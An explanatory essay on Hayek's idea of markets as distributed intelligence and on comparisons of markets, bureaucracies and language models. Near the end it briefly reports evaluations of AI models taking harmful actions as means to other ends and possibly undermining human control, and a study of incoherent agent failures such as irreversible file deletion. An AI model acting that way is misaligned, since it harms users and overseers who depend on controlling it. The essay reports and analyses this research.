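# Markets as Distributed Superintelligence: Hayek's Idea in Arguments about AI

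## How prices use knowledge that nobody holds in full

Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe markets as a superhuman intelligence that people already live with. The idea draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that an economy can use far more knowledge than any person or office could hold. It can do this because market prices let buyers and sellers adjust to one another without a common plan. Economists call these prices together the price system.

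The comparison matters in arguments about AI because people draw very different lessons from it. The economist Robin Hanson expects law and competition to restrain AI much as they restrain firms today. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi group language models with markets and bureaucracies. Other writers treat market forecasts as an example of superhuman accuracy.

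A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that developers train on very large bodies of text to predict and produce text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a collective superintelligence if it is made of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A market also involves many minds. The question of what it does with their knowledge is older, and economists first debated it in an argument about socialism.

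### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns every factory and mine. Its citizens could still trade consumer goods, even for money, and exchange rates would form as, for example, beer drinkers swapped their soft drink rations with teetotallers. But nobody would buy or sell a turbine or a coal seam, so these would have no prices. The authorities might know that they wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil, but they could not work out the most economical way to get it. To choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, they would have to compare long chains of production, and without prices they would have no common unit for adding up what each chain consumes.

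Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, answered Mises in 1936 and 1937. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already written the equilibrium of an economy as a system of simultaneous equations, with prices among the unknowns. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of them. Lange replied that nobody had to, because a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would announce an arbitrary set of prices, and the managers of state enterprises would respond by producing at the lowest cost. The board would then raise the price of goods in shortage and lower the price of goods in surplus until supply matched demand.

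In his often-quoted essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that allocating resources would be a problem of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant facts, but argued that no single mind ever has them. Much of what matters is dispersed knowledge, which is knowledge of particular needs, resources and circumstances that is spread over many people. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living from filling half-empty steamers. Statisticians cannot pass such knowledge to a central office, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. The person on the spot therefore has to decide. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but Hayek argued that it is very little, only how scarce the things he uses have become relative to one another.

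### Tin, with numbers

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin turns up somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. Users elsewhere see a higher price and economise. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too. The adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made of tin, though hardly anyone who adjusts knows the original cause.

Suppose three manufacturers buy tin, and at a price of p thousand dollars a tonne they want 50 − p, 40 − 2p and 30 − 2p tonnes, or 120 − 5p in total. If the mines supply 100 tonnes, the market clears when 120 − 5p = 100, so the price is $4,000 a tonne. If a mine then closes and supply falls to 70 tonnes, the market clears when 120 − 5p = 70, and the price rises to $10,000 a tonne.

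| Manufacturer | Tonnes wanted at price p | Tonnes at p = 4 | Tonnes at p = 10 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 − p | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| B | 40 − 2p | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 30 − 2p | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 120 − 5p | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The cuts add up to the missing 30 tonnes, though none of the three knows that a mine has closed or what the other two need. They would have made the same cuts if the price had risen for another reason. If the mine had stayed open but a newcomer had arrived who would buy 30 tonnes at any price, demand would have been 150 − 5p against a supply of 100. The price p would again have been 10, and A, B and C would have cut back by 6, 12 and 12 tonnes as before.

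It also matters how the cuts are divided among the manufacturers. An official who ordered each one to give up 10 tonnes would also save 30 tonnes, but A would then value one more tonne at $14,000, while B and C would each value one more at $9,000. Moving two tonnes from B and two from C to A would be worth $48,000 to A and cost B and C a total of $38,000. At a common price of $10,000 a tonne, all three value their last tonne equally, so no such transfer would add value.

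Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system in which producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. This slightly understates what prices do. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, a commentary on the essay, describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it. A ministry circular asking firms to save tin would supply only the message. Hayek also thought prices were one of the ways people benefit from knowledge they do not have by following symbols and rules they do not understand, and that language was another.

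Prices leave out a great deal, however. A buyer who sees only a price of 10 cannot tell why tin is scarce, and so cannot tell whether to redesign a product or wait out a bad month. Wants affect the price only if money backs them. Suppose a hospital workshop badly needs five tonnes but can pay at most 3. It gets none at either 4 or 10, and both prices would be the same if the workshop did not exist. Mises had pointed out in 1920 that a calculation of a waterworks' profitability in money cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. This did not trouble him much, since people can weigh the waterfall directly, alongside the accounts.

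Near the end of his life, when computers could solve such equations, Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, after his death. In it he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". His planning board of the 1930s would have found the new tin price by trial and error. It might try 8 and find that users want 80 tonnes when only 70 exist, then try 12 and find that they want 60, and then settle on 10. Lange wrote that real markets also work by trial and error, but slowly. Each wrong price along the way causes gains or losses for somebody, and sometimes the process fluctuates or never settles, as in the business cycle. A computer, he argued, would reach 10 at once, and its intermediate guesses would harm nobody. He still saw a role for markets. Some problems were too big for any computer, and because consumers already bought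 their goods in markets, planners would have to check computed forecasts against what people actually bought.

### Computation or discovery

A computer can calculate 10 only if someone first enters 50, 40 and 30, and the rate at which each manufacturer cuts back as the price rises. Readers of Hayek disagree about where those numbers would come from.

On the computational reading, the numbers exist, scattered among the manufacturers, and the market finds the price without anyone having to collect them. The tin passage supports this reading, because Hayek allowed there that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same solution, which he called "just conceptually possible". If this reading fully explains the market's advantage, then the advantage is that the market saves the work of gathering and processing information, and better machines can gradually reduce it.

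On the other reading, there is much less knowledge to collect. Some of what people contribute is tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state, and some would not exist without competition. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. People have skills that they could not "report to a government agency", above all an ability to notice certain conditions, and they can use this ability well only when prices show them where to look. Manufacturer A finds out what he would do at a price of 10 when the price reaches 10, perhaps because an engineer then tries aluminium, so he does not know the schedule 50 − p in advance.

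Hayek argued that where competition is useful, nobody can measure how well it works, because doing so would require the facts that competition is used to discover. One can only compare societies that rely on it with societies that do not. He conceded that an economy would produce more if someone could gather all its knowledge in one place and enter it into a computer, but he thought this an unfair standard because no known method could meet it. Enthusiasts for AI planning think such a method is now in sight.

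The comparison with AI depends on whether markets compute or discover. If they compute, a market does the same kind of work as an AI system, and it is an early, rather slow superintelligence that a faster one may replace. If they discover, most of the intelligence lies in the people who compete and in what competition leads them to try, so an AI trained on a market's records would have the past results but not the process that produces new ones.

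One argument for markets does not rely on tacit knowledge. Albrecht (2023) set it out in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, a reply to a Twitter thread by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with Hayek, measured the information an economic arrangement needs by the size of its message space, which is roughly the number of separate messages it takes for everyone to confirm that a proposed outcome suits them. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no arrangement with efficient outcomes needs a smaller message space than a competitive market, and Jordan proved in 1982 that all others need a larger one. Albrecht infers that faster computers cannot change this ranking. He is right, but needing fewer messages matters less when they take almost no effort to send. The theorems also assume that buyers and sellers know exactly what they would pay or accept, which is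 doubtful on the discovery reading. Albrecht himself says that the bigger problem for planners is tacit knowledge, and products that nobody has yet imagined.

### Who should decide once machines can learn local knowledge

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, offer the most exact account of what AI might do to Hayek's argument. They focus on the firm, and one of their examples is a chain of cafes with a headquarters and two local managers. They analyse it with the property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that contracts cannot cover everything. For example, no contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Her effort depends on the share of the proceeds she expects to receive later, which in turn depends on who owns the ovens. If she owns hers, she can bargain for a larger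 share because she could leave and still run a cafe.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the managers cannot team up without headquarters. A manager's incentive then has three parts: 1/3 of what her effort adds when everyone works together, 1/6 of what it adds when she works with headquarters only, and 1/2 of what it adds when she works alone. The 1/3 part is the same whoever owns the ovens, so it does not affect the comparison.

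Write v for what her effort adds in partnership with headquarters when only her own cafe is involved. If headquarters owns both cafes it can coordinate them, which multiplies v by some factor λ, but alone she can do nothing. That gives her λv/6. If she owns her cafe she gets v/6 from the partnership plus αv/2 from her fallback, where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of v that she could realise without headquarters. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

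λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If α is 0.5, coordination must multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5.

The model incorporates Hayek's point by adding another asset, each manager's local knowledge, without which her oven is useless. Suppose she cannot hand it over. Even if headquarters owns both ovens, when it works with only one manager it cannot use the other oven, because it lacks the other manager's knowledge. That partnership then has no coordination gain, so headquarters gets no benefit from ownership, while the managers lose their fallback. The managers should therefore own the ovens, however large λ is.

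AI alters the result through two channels. One is codification. If software can extract a manager's know-how from sales data, sensors and transcripts, headquarters can own the knowledge together with the oven, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. The other is processing capacity. If headquarters can keep track of only K cafes out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

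With 21 cafes and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can handle seven of them needs λ above 4.65, and one that can handle all 21 needs λ above only 1.55. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that powerful AI will tend to move decision rights to the centre, with larger firms, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence fits their argument, but it is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to set when each store mixed dough and gave out free samples. The four largest US retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% now. Chains also grow for reasons other than technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not claim that past trends predict what powerful AI will do.

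The model is a limited test of the two readings because it assumes that knowledge a manager could not transfer becomes transferable, and the algebra only works out the consequences. The support for that assumption comes from examples such as Walmart's use of sales data to know local customers better than a shopkeeper would. The headquarters in the model also still buys flour and sells coffee in markets, so even complete centralisation inside every chain would not address Mises's question. This outcome fits what Hayek called a "half-way house" between central planning and competition, which is planning by organised industries, or monopoly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow that local decisions may do better in times of turbulence and innovation, which is a large exception if Hayek was right that economic problems arise only from change.

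Acemoglu (2023), in an essay he wrote after the Twitter thread, dismissed "AI socialism" on other grounds. Even if an AI could do all the collecting and computing that a market does, which he called "a very big if", whoever controlled it would hold alarming power. Stalin, he argued, had enough information when he starved Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take the grain; the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. This argument holds on either reading of Hayek, since it concerns what planners want rather than what they can work out. Acemoglu was more worried about centralisation within capitalism, and pointed to Google and Microsoft and to the prospect of a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He proposed regulation to keep information decentralised, whereas generations of Hayek's readers had used the 1945 essay to argue against regulation of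 all kinds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect centralisation to be efficient, share his concern about the political power that comes with it.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* replies directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, defending the discovery reading with two arguments. The weaker one concerns tacit knowledge. A bank manager senses that something is wrong with a borrower but cannot list the cues. The essay argues that a machine could not replace her, because any training data reflects somebody's choice of what to record and because she has her own reputation at stake. But machines can learn some skills from examples even when people cannot explain them. The essay concedes this for driving, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi had used to illustrate tacit knowledge and which self-driving cars now do well. It holds that judging people is a different kind of skill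 from driving, but gives little reason to think the difference will last.

The stronger argument concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, and it sold. Even a planner with perfect sensors would have found no demand for the Walkman before the launch, because the product partly created that demand. The argument seems right, but it shows only that an economy needs to try products out, not who should run the trials. An AI system could design a product, put it on sale and see what happened. It would then be one more competitor, and the economy would still need rivals with different hunches and customers free not to buy.

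### When traders read too much into a price

Both readings assume that prices mostly inform people correctly. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, in their 2017 article *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm*, accept Hayek's picture of the economy as an information processor but deny that his free-market policies follow from it. Because prices are informative, traders try to extract information from them, which can destabilise the market.

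In the tin market, the price has just gone from 4 to 10, and the manufacturers, who do not know why, take the rise as a sign that tin will get scarcer. They order an extra 10 tonnes in total to store. Demand is now 130 − 5p against the same supply of 70 tonnes, so the price goes to 12. Supply has not fallen again, but the price would also have gone to 12 if another mine had closed and cut supply to 60 tonnes. A manufacturer who takes the new rise for a second closure, and orders more to store, pushes the price up again. He cannot tell the two cases apart because he is acting on the price without knowing its cause, which is the behaviour Hayek admired.

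## How language models resemble markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi think large language models resemble markets and bureaucracies because all three condense more knowledge than anyone could absorb into something short enough to act on, and lose a good deal of it in the process. A manufacturer who sees only the price of tin, for example, benefits from the simplification until a missing detail matters. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that LLMs belong with these older institutions, and that people who fear LLMs as minds with plans of their own have misunderstood them.

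### From the Singularity to the shoggoth

The argument began as a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010). Futurists use the word Singularity for a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Shalizi wrote that it had already happened, in the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. Technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, and had disoriented everybody. Shalizi argued that the self-regulating market and the modern bureaucracy were vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which treated even the people who staffed them as disposable. Shalizi said these systems had a "drive" to expand, but thought the words "agenda" and "purpose" were too human for them.

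LLMs entered this argument only in 2023, through a cartoon. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, trace the cartoon to a Twitter post from the end of December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It shows two tentacled, many-eyed creatures. One is labeled "GPT-3", after an OpenAI language model, and the other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", wears a small smiley mask. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind that people rated highly. The creatures are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which an alien race creates them as slaves and they rebel. The cartoon spread among people who worry about AI, who took it to mean that a chatbot's polite answers are a thin cover over something alien that may turn on its makers.

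Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist, used the shoggoth image but drew the opposite lesson from it. They wrote that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. In a longer version published that July, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) described what lies behind the mask as human after all, because it is the mass of what people have said and written, seen from outside. In his account, LLMs are the youngest of these systems, and none of them is intelligent or "capable of making choices on their own behalf", so a revolt of the machines is the wrong thing to fear. The essay recommended managing the new monster like the old ones, by setting one against another, as when voters hold bureaucrats to account.

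The economist Brad DeLong admired the essay but found it too gloomy. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he wrote that the cruelty of these systems is a third of the story, and that the rest is how productive and intelligent they make people collectively. Farrell replied that he and Shalizi agreed nobody could do without these systems.

### What goes in, what comes out and what gets lost

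The comparison is easiest to follow step by step.

| | Market | Bureaucracy | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Offers to buy and sell | Surveys, registers and reports | Text that people wrote, and their ratings of answers |
| How it shrinks | Bids and offers settle on a price | Officials sort cases into set categories | Training tunes the model to predict the next word |
| What comes out | A price | A record, a statistic or a ruling | New text in reply to a prompt |
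| What drops out | Reasons, and needs without money behind them | Whatever the form has no box for | Exact sources, and much that is rare or new |
| Who tends to gain | People with money, and traders who know what the price hides | Rulers, and people who fit the categories | Owners of models, and users with common questions |
| Who tends to lose | People who cannot pay | People in the wrong category, or in none | Writers who earn less from their work, and people the text seldom mentions |

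The account of bureaucracy comes from the anthropologist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described the premodern state as partly blind because it hardly knew who its subjects were, what land they held or what the land yielded. Tax collectors had trouble identifying people in villages where many men shared a name. States therefore imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and surveys of who held which plot. Scott thought they did so mainly to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and prevent rebellion. He compared the results to abridged maps, which show only what the mapmaker needs.

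The usual analogy for how language models lose information comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. To save space, its software stored a single copy of any patches of a page that looked alike. When workers copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The copy looked sharp, so nobody had a reason to doubt it. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, and Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web because it keeps the gist and fills the gaps with plausible text. He compared its made-up facts to the wrong room sizes.

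*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, suggested instead that training removes randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and that the model adds randomness back when it writes. On this view, a model's text is a new sample of the kind of thing people write, not necessarily a damaged copy of any particular page. Farrell accepted Chiang's JPEG comparison but denied that it set LLMs apart, because prices, official categories and opinion polls lose as much information, perhaps more.

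The wheat trade, which the historian William Cronon describes in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), is the clearest example of who profits from the loss. Until the railroads came, midwestern farmers shipped grain in sacks, and each farm's wheat stayed separate until a buyer had looked at a sample and named a price. Chicago's steam-powered elevators, tall warehouses that lifted loose grain on conveyor belts and dropped it into bins, could move a bushel from train to ship for half a cent. But half-empty bins wasted money, so the operators wanted to mix different farmers' grain. In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, an association of merchants, made this possible by defining three categories of wheat, and by 1860 there were ten grades. A farmer who delivered wheat now got a receipt for an equal quantity of the same grade. A dealer in New York could buy 5,000 bushels of No. 2 spring wheat by telegraph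 without seeing any of it.

A grade hides differences between lots, but the elevator owners could still see them. Suppose No. 1 wheat may contain at most 2% dirt and sells for $1 a bushel, while No. 2 sells for 90 cents. An elevator owner buys 500 bushels with 1% dirt as No. 1 and 500 bushels with 3% dirt as No. 2, and pays $950. Mixed together they contain 2% dirt, so all 1,000 bushels pass as No. 1 and sell for $1,000. The first farmer got nothing extra for wheat cleaner than the rule required. The second got 10 cents a bushel less because of dirt that the owner then sold at the full price. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, take the case from Cronon and add that the farmers felt robbed but had trouble organising against rules that looked merely technical. They expect people who lose out to AI to have the same trouble, and for a stronger reason, since often nobody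 can say what a model has filtered out. The case also fits DeLong's two thirds, because the grades that cost farmers money also opened distant markets to them.

### Cultural technology and coarse-graining

In 2025 the argument appeared in the journal Science, without the monster imagery and with two more authors, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called the debate about models as intelligent agents, or systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals, "fundamentally misconceived". The sharper phrase "category error" comes from the 2026 essay's description of the paper. Gopnik had already called LLMs a cultural technology, like print or a library catalogue, because they give people access to what others have learned. The paper also calls them a social technology, meaning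 a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. An applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through the chat window, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues also argued that language models, unlike people, do not perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it or set themselves new goals. They wrote that a model merely samples text and has no conception of truth, and that more data and computing power will not change that. They allowed that some other kind of machine might one day become an agent, since brains can produce agency.

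The 2026 essay is based on the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer. Simon held that people cannot work out the best course in a complicated world, so they settle for one that is good enough and build institutions to direct their limited attention. Farrell and Shalizi restate this in terms of coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and discard the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so a monkey can decide whether to fight without remembering every earlier fight. Villagers can keep track of one another by gossip, but a society of millions needs coarse-grainings such as prices, censuses and official categories. An LLM is likewise a coarse-graining of a vast body of text.

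This adds to the 2023 comparison a prediction about where LLMs will fail. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, so the models do worse on rare cases and may give no sign of it. A clerk can rethink what a rule was for when a case is unusual, whereas an algorithm may apply the rule with full confidence. The essay cites the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public consultations, where software sorts thousands of comments into familiar themes and tends to miss any that raise a new problem.

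Farrell and Shalizi use this to argue against the hope that AI will replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Officials often have to choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, and no algorithm could have determined the right balance. Subordinates also influence what information reaches the central authorities. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. If leaders rely on LLM summaries, local officials can doctor the documents being summarized. Farrell and Shalizi still expect LLMs to be very good at some administrative work, such as translating between the jargons of different armed services.

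### Do models only condense, and do they choose?

The claim that LLMs only condense what people have written was easier to defend in 2023, when Chiang could point out that GPT-3 got only 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently because it did not carry the one. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and automatic tests score them, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method that follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49, and a system that only condensed textbooks would not have improved on it. By 2026 models were also proving results that mathematicians had left open. Such work may well combine published techniques, but so does most work by mathematicians.

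Chiang's image also leaves out a stage of training. Developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. The model can learn things this way that nobody has written down, which is closer to what Hayek called discovery than to compression. Chiang suggested that his image would stop applying once models could write text good enough to train new models on, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. Models can now do this for tasks where a program can throw out the failures. No program can check cover letters that way, so the image still fits some of what models do.

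Language models seem to make choices when they carry out long tasks, because they have to pick an approach and try another if it fails. *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (Pepinsky 2026) distinguishes models that answer questions from systems that carry out a whole workflow, such as running a statistical analysis and saving the finished tables. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the same tasks take skilled people. In March 2025 it estimated that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. In 2026 the best models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

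However, Farrell's phrase was "on their own behalf", and that part is harder to refute, because a model that spends a day repairing software is pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that models may take harmful actions as a means to some other end, but considers it unproven that they can form a lasting aim of undermining human control. The evidence is therefore consistent with Farrell's narrower claim. It is much harder to reconcile with the Science paper's comparison of LLMs with library card catalogues, since a catalogue cannot carry out a task such as repairing software.

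### The reply that models are not optimisers

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi respond to descriptions of models as goal-seekers by arguing that LLMs are not optimisers. An optimising procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, but that does not make the finished model a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal. They add that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that greater scale will not readily fix this.

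Their evidence is a study from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the simplest case, a coding task has one test, and a model passes it in a fraction p of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. High incoherence therefore does not mean poor performance, since a model that passes nine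 times out of ten scores 0.9 and one that always fails scores 0.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this, but when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

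In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser step by step as it searched for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance, but an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

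All this gives Farrell and Shalizi's argument much less support than it needs. Hägele and colleagues write that LLMs are not optimisers "prior to reinforcement learning" and have to be trained to act like them. The 2026 essay omits that condition, although developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, including the ones in the study. In reply to a critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the study's authors wrote that they expect smarter models "to act more like optimizers", and that the study was about what the remaining failures look like. Another conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for something as specific as whether errors repeat across samples. The team also did the research in the summer of 2025, with models that could handle only much shorter tasks than today's.

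A simpler objection comes from Simon. If people settle for good enough because they cannot optimise, they are not optimisers either, yet nobody doubts that they are agents. The hot-mess result helps us judge what kind of accident a long-running AI system might cause, but it does not show that the system is the same kind of thing as a price or a census.

### Live prices and recorded text

Even as an account of information processing, the comparison has two weak points, both of which Farrell and Shalizi noticed. Prices change with every trade, whereas the largest LLMs cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. A model trained before the tin mine closed will still describe tin as cheap. It can look up today's price, but that information comes from the market. The delay also has an advantage, because users who act on a model's answer do not immediately change the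 model, whereas manufacturers who hoard tin because its price has risen push the price up further.

The second and more important difference is that markets and states need people to keep operating, while an LLM runs on computer chips and draws on a record of what people have already produced. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a blog post to accompany the Economist essay, Shalizi remarked that markets and states do not just take in the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". A commenter on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a Language Log post about the essay, applied this difference to the shoggoth argument, pointing out that the AI people fear would exist independently of humanity, while a market would disappear if humanity did. A strike by every trader would stop the tin market the same morning, but existing models would go on answering as before if every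 writer went on strike. The writers' strike would hold back only the next generation of models, and would have the least effect in subjects where a program can check the answers.

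## What a market can and cannot do as an intelligence

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that a market can allocate goods almost perfectly even when the traders are computer programs that pick their prices at random. Their finding is the best evidence that some of a market's intelligence lies in its rules rather than in its traders. An intelligence might also forecast and plan. Some markets are superhuman forecasters, since share prices are very hard to outguess, but no market picks a plan the way a chess program picks a move.

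### Traders who bid at random

The experiment grew out of the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he doubted this and started a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, where students wrote programs that traded with one another. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code.

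Each market had 12 traders. Every buyer had a private value for each unit, the most it was worth to that buyer, and every seller had a private cost. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a trade takes place whenever a bid and an ask meet. Gode and Sunder used two kinds of program, which Ladley (2012) describes in a review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. The unconstrained kind chose prices at random from 1 to 200, even ones that would lose it money. The constrained kind also chose at random, but a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind remembered or learned anything. For comparison, business students traded under the same rules.

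Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total they could have made. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome is for the top three buyers to buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses money, but each of the five trades yields only 1, so efficiency is 5/15, or 33%. High efficiency therefore requires the auction to match the right buyers with the right sellers, as well as traders who avoid losses.

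It did so remarkably well. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the efficiency percentages for five markets with different supply and demand.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses allowed | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

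The constrained programs finished within one percentage point of the students in the first four markets, ahead in two and behind in two, and beat them by about seven points in the fifth. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, then turned to simple mathematics.

Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 10, a large crowd of others value it at v, which is less than 10, and each bids at random between zero and its own value. In a large crowd somebody will bid almost v, so the unit goes to the wrong buyer whenever the first buyer bids less than v. That happens with probability v/10, and it wastes 10 − v, so the expected loss is

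v(10 − v)/10.

The expected loss is 0.9 both when v is 1, because mistakes are large but rare, and when v is 9, because they are small but common. The worst case is v = 5, where the expected loss is 2.5, a quarter of the possible gain. This agrees with the minimum efficiency of 75% that Sunder reports for auctions in which only buyers bid. When sellers make offers too, the minimum rises to 81%. A lottery would nearly always give the unit to someone in the crowd, and if the crowd hardly valued it, efficiency would be close to zero. Most of the efficiency comes from the rule that the highest bid wins, though no bidder is aiming for it.

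Gode and Sunder also reported that prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand, but this finding has held up less well. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from that level when the supply and demand curves are not roughly mirror images. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more units for sale than buyers want. Competition should bring the price down to 50, but random sellers never ask for less than 50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price is higher. Every buyer who values the good at more than 50 may still get it, so the criticism weakens the claim about prices much more than the claim about efficiency. Cliff and Bruten also wrote slightly more sophisticated programs that adjusted their profit margins in response to market activity, and these behaved much more like human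 traders.

Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat also object to the efficiency claim. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, they point out that Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint, as if it were one of the market's rules. An exchange can stop people from bidding money they do not have, but it cannot stop a buyer from paying more than a thing is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. The ban is a small piece of good sense that the programmers gave each trader, and without it efficiency in market 4 fell from 98.2% to 48.8%. Tubaro reaches much the same conclusion, and Sunder himself now writes that the traders need "the judgment to avoid losses".

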